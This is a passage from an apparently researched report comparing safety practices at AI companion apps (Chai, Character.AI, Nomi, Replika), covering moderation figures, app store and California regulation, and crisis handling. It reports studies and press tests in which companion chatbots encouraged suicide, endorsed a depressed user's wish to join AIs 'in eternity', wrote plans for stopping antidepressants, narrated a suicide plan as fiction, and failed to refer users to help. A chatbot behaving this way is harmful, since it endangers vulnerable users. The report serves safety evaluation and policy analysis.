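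| Confirmed reports of child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,527 | 8 | 2 |

Character.AI had 37 safety workers, including 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. With about 20 million monthly users, it had one safety worker for every 540,000 users. Chai's count of safety workers includes both moderators and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Nomi had seven staff in total and said they spent some time on safety, although none was assigned to it.

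As with lawsuits, Character.AI's larger audience makes these counts a poor guide to which app is safest. Each company also counted breaches of its own rules. Nomi's companions are private, so usually only the user can report a breach.

Audience size alone cannot explain the differences between the two companies' figures, because Character.AI confirmed about six times as many pornography reports as Chai but about 190 times as many reports of child sexual exploitation and abuse. Character.AI had far more child users and more moderators, which may account for some of the difference. Chai's users may also have reported less of this material, or its small team may have confirmed fewer of their reports. The published figures do not show how much each of these factors contributed.

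### Apple's review of Chai

App stores can impose rules faster than a regulator can, because a companion app removed from them loses its main route to new customers. On 12 July 2026 Chai announced in a PR Newswire release that it was "currently in the Apple App Store Review Process". In the same release, Beauchamp said the whole team had worked from 9am to 9pm on a Saturday to finish the new safety system as fast as possible. This suggests more than a routine update, although the announcement could describe one, because Apple reviews every new version of an app.

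The release gives no reason for the review and does not state whether Apple had removed the app. Chai was in the German store on 20 June, three weeks earlier. AppSprint's *CHAI* (2026), a tracker page checked on 11 October, estimates 200,000 App Store downloads a month but has no current ranking for the app. This is weak evidence that Chai was available in October, and its availability on 6 December is unconfirmed.

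PiunikaWeb's *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS* reported that Chai was missing from both Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2023. It was back on Apple's by 25 October.

On 25 November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, a Chai competitor with 11 million monthly users, from the App Store worldwide. *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026) links the removal to reports that Talkie's characters had sent sexual messages to children. Apple cited sexual content, according to AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026). Chai's permissive rules on sexual content could therefore put its access to iPhone users at risk.

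### California's new age rule

California, where Chai is based, will soon require companion apps to do more than state a minimum age. The legislature passed the bill requiring this, SB 1119, on 31 August 2026, and the governor signed it on 10 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the law.

The state's 2025 chatbot law gave minors extra protection only when a company "knows" that a user is under 18, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. A company therefore had fewer duties if it avoided finding out. SB 1119 removes that advantage by requiring companies to either determine each user's age or apply the new protections for children to everyone.

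The second option would badly hurt the business of an app that sells romance or long conversations. By default, the chatbot could not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and users could chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. The company would have to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest or encouraging users to rely on it for emotional support. For people it knew to be adults, the company could relax the default settings but not the other protections. Chai, Replika and Nomi will almost certainly determine users' ages instead.

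The main method is an age signal. A phone's operating system or app store asks for the user's age and sends an age range to each app that requests it. If the signal is not enough to determine someone's age, the company must use the result of another age-determination process under state law. Adults-only services must also publish how they comply.

Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. The age requirement has no start date of its own, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

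The signal should make it harder for a child to enter a false age in each new app. But it depends on the age someone gave the operating system or app store, so a child using a parent's phone or account could appear to Chai as an adult.

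## What the apps do when a user mentions suicide

When a user mentions suicide, a companion app has to recognise the risk, reply suitably, point the user to human help, and keep checking what the chatbot writes afterwards. An app can do one of these well and still fail at the next.

Chatbots recognize suicide risk most easily when the user is explicit. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025) tested ten therapy and companion chatbots, and all ten responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide. But three of them, including both companion chatbots, supported the wish of a simulated girl with depression to join her AI friends "in eternity". Fiction makes risk harder to recognize, because a user may write about a suicidal character without being at risk, or may use a character to say something they could not say as themselves.

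A chatbot that recognises a crisis may still respond badly, for instance by agreeing that the user is a burden or by sending them to the wrong place for help. Scienceline describes a study of 29 chatbots, most built for mental health, in which 23 suggested emergency care. Of those 23, 18 first gave a phone number for another country.

A character that answers well at first may not keep doing so. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) tested five therapist characters on Character.AI with a user who wanted to stop taking antidepressants. The characters discouraged this at first, but two later supported it and wrote personal plans for reducing the dose.

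### Chai's first crisis message

Chai introduced a crisis message in March 2023, after it learned of the death of Pierre, the Belgian user. Shortly before Chai added the message, the newspaper De Standaard had created a Chai character called Shirley and posed as a depressed person. Shirley tried to cheer the user up a few times and then encouraged suicide, and the app offered no helpline. The newspaper sent a screenshot to Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan, who replied a few days later with a screenshot of the new crisis message.

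William Beauchamp told Vice that the app would now show "a helpful text underneath" any conversation that might be unsafe, as Twitter and Instagram did. In his example, a user asked a character called Emiko what it thought of suicide, and a helpline appeared with the answer. But the message did not stop the chatbots from writing harmful replies. When Vice tried the app, they still gave dangerous information to a tester who asked for help to die.

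These tests are more than three years old and are no guide to how Chai's current models behave.

### Chai's second model

By 2025 Chai had a different system, which it described to eSafety. The regulator had asked whether the companies used sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text is positive, negative or neutral and can show that a conversation is becoming darker. Chai said it "purposefully" did not, because it considered it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". A happy user can write a tragic scene that sentiment analysis would rate as negative.

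Chai uses a classifier to judge the user's intent rather than their choice of words. If the classifier detects an intent to self-harm, the app sends the message to a different model, which makes clear that the message is not appropriate for the service. Chai said this model provides "resources and de-escalation for self-harm".

This is a sensible design for an app with millions of user-made characters, because a character written to be cruel or possessive is a poor choice to answer someone in crisis. But if the classifier misses a message, the original character answers it.

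It is also unclear whether the second model gave anyone a helpline in 2025. One of eSafety's main findings is that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, but the same report includes Chai's statement about "resources" and does not explain the conflict.

Timing may explain the discrepancy. Chai also told eSafety that it was "rolling out" a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm, and eSafety lists real-time redirection among the changes that companies made or planned after receiving their notices. The finding may therefore describe July to September 2025, while Chai's statement may describe a system that reached most users later. It is also possible that the "resources" were general advice rather than a helpline. eSafety does not mention the crisis message of 2023. If that message was still working in 2025, neither explanation accounts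 for eSafety's finding.

### Character.AI, Nomi and Replika

Character.AI's system was simpler but clearly included a referral. It checked users' messages against a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm. When a message contained one, the app directed the user to help. In the version for under-18s, a classifier also checked the chatbot's replies and could trigger the same referral. Character.AI filtered harmful replies to adults too, but this did not trigger a referral, so an adult who avoided the listed terms would not be directed to help.

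Character.AI's more thorough referral system was meant for minors, but the company later ended open-ended chat for them. It told eSafety that it was developing sentiment analysis to detect when a user is in crisis and intervene, the approach Chai had rejected.

Character.AI's safeguards have also missed explicit statements of suicidal intent, which a term list should at least catch. In an earlier test, Futurism made such statements to a character that advertised expertise in suicide prevention. The character never suggested a hotline, and the pop-up Character.AI had promised did not appear.

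Nomi relied mainly on its language model to recognize and respond to distress. It told eSafety that a properly trained model learns to detect distress and can respond "intuitively and empathetically", so it didn't need a separate detector. It also said it had held back models that failed its self-harm tests. eSafety found that Nomi, like Chai, did not direct users to sources of help.

After September 2025, Nomi gave every companion a hidden instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm. That was at least seven months after the press reported that a Nomi chatbot had told a user to kill himself. The instruction may make such replies less likely, but it does not provide a helpline, and a model can fail to follow it.

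Replika sends a link to a suicide prevention hotline if a user seems suicidal, according to 404 Media. On its help page, Replika tells people in crisis to leave the app, call emergency services and look for trusted hotlines in their area, but it does not name one. Luka did not have to answer eSafety's questions, so there is no comparable account of how Replika decides that someone is at risk.

### How Character.AI and Replika performed in tests

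Two research teams published tests of both Character.AI and Replika in 2026. Neither team tested Chai or Nomi.

The larger test comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research group FAR.AI. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested three Character.AI characters, Replika and four general-purpose assistants. A language model played six people in crisis, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. Each version had ten 20-turn conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 120 conversations per chatbot and 960 in all.

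Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked the chatbots' replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, confirming hopeless beliefs or encouraging the user to act. It could give a single reply several flags. The table shows the share of conversations with at least five flags.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harm flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
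| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The friendly character did about as badly as the bully, and the therapist did worst. Replika did somewhat better than all three, but mainly with users who had no suicide plan. It averaged 6 flags per conversation with those users and 18 with users who had a plan, while the average for GPT-5.5 fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Liao and colleagues caution that the judging model may react more strongly to explicit messages, but that would not explain why Replika's average rose while GPT-5.5's fell.

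The companion chatbots rarely pointed users to help. Character.AI and Replika together gave a crisis referral in only 5.4% of conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts and 17.9% of conversations with users who had a suicide plan. For the general assistants, the figures were 82.9% and 96.7%.

In one conversation, Character.AI's "Best Friend" retold a man's suicide plan as though narrating a novel. A content filter didn't interrupt until turn 18, and the character resumed the story at turn 19. The app never offered a crisis resource. In another conversation, the widow told Replika that she was about to end her life, and it answered as if wishing her a good night's sleep.

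Some harm flags cover milder faults, such as replacing professional care, so a high score does not mean that a chatbot encouraged suicide. But in 70.8% of companion conversations with simulated users who had a plan, the judging model flagged at least one of the most serious faults: glorifying or normalising suicide, moving the user closer to acting, or giving harmful instructions. Six experts reviewed the fault definitions, but a single AI model applied them. The simulated users also used Singapore's languages and local English, which may have affected some chatbots more than others.

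A study with human judges also found a gap in referrals between companion chatbots and general assistants. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 chatbots on three teenage emergencies: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. Companion chatbots referred the user to specific help in 5 of 45 conversations, and general assistants did so in 22 of 30. The paper gives no results for individual apps.

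The second test of Character.AI and Replika covered a wider range of risks. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) simulated nine users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders or an incel identity, and took them through 25 risky scenarios. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, compared with 35.7% of Character.AI's 1,586. These percentages are lower than those of Liao and colleagues partly because they count single replies rather than whole conversations. They also include replies about food, drugs and violent fantasies, so they don't measure how often the apps fail suicidal users.

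Replika did better than Character.AI in both studies, although the few characters tested cannot represent the millions on Character.AI. Both apps performed poorly, even though Character.AI had described more safeguards to eSafety than Chai or Nomi had. Chai's and Nomi's descriptions of their safeguards are therefore weak evidence of how their chatbots would behave in the same test.

### Why user reports are not a measure of harm

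From July to September 2025, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm material worldwide, while Chai confirmed 28 and Nomi 2. Like the counts for sexual material, these counts depend on each app's audience, staff and rules. Nomi's terms did not specifically prohibit instructions for self-harm, so it is unclear what Nomi would have counted as a breach.

Someone in crisis may not report a chatbot, particularly if they welcome what it tells them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The survey covered chatbots in general and relied on the adolescents' memories, but if even a small fraction of those accounts are accurate, user reports miss most cases.

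### What California requires

The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, a 2025 law that Megan Garcia helped bring about, bars a companion chatbot from talking to users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intent to self-harm, the app must show a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

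Chai has published a protocol. Its *Safety Center* says the app scans every message in real time for self-harm content, and either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer answer. When a user expresses intent to self-harm, the app shows a notice with crisis services. The page also links to a directory of helplines in more than 175 countries, which could help users avoid numbers for the wrong country. The protocol is probably newer than Chai's answers to eSafety, because the same page describes age checks by selfie or identity document that Chai did not have when it gave those answers. Chai does not say how often the scan misses a message.

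Replika's help page gives users advice but does not describe how the app detects or handles a crisis. It is unconfirmed whether Luka, Character Technologies or Glimpse.AI has published a protocol elsewhere.

From 1 July 2027, companies must also report their number of crisis referrals to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). These counts will be hard to interpret. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* points out that language models still miss passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish not to wake up. An app that misses more of them will report fewer referrals and may appear to have fewer users in danger.

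### The companies' case against blunt filters

Chai and Nomi both avoid simple filters, Chai on the grounds that they misread fiction and Nomi on the grounds that they interrupt a relationship the user may depend on. Crisis Now recounts a 2024 interview in which Nomi's chief executive, Alex Cardinell, defended keeping the companion in character when a user mentions self-harm. The interviewer, Casey Newton, replied that this was a clear case for the company to step in and "provide resources".

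Chai is right that word lists and sentiment scores would flag much of crime and horror fiction. But stories can also hide real danger, as when Character.AI's "Best Friend" turned a man's plan into a narrative. The problem Chai describes is a reason to build a better detector, which Chai says it has done, and to test it on conversations that mix real distress with fiction.

The evidence is weaker for Nomi's position that referrals get in the way of empathy. Liao and colleagues found that, with users who had suicidal thoughts, general assistants gave more referrals than companion chatbots and also showed more non-judgmental listening, about 11 times per conversation compared with about 7. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each asked a simulated girl in their first reply whether she was thinking of hurting herself, and told her they were glad she had reached out. However, the assistants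 were not playing a character, and it may be harder for a companion app to respond this way without spoiling the role-play.

There is some evidence that companion apps help people in crisis. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. An app that cut off every user who mentioned suicide might lose that benefit. But according to 404 Media, Replika was already sending hotline links at the time of the study, so the result is not evidence against sending them.

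None of these studies compared real users who received a crisis notice with similar users who did not. Some people may well close the app when a notice appears and talk to nobody. Showing the helpline while continuing the conversation should reduce that risk. Chai's protocol allows this when the app substitutes a safer answer, but it also lets the app refuse to reply, which would leave a distressed user with only the notice.
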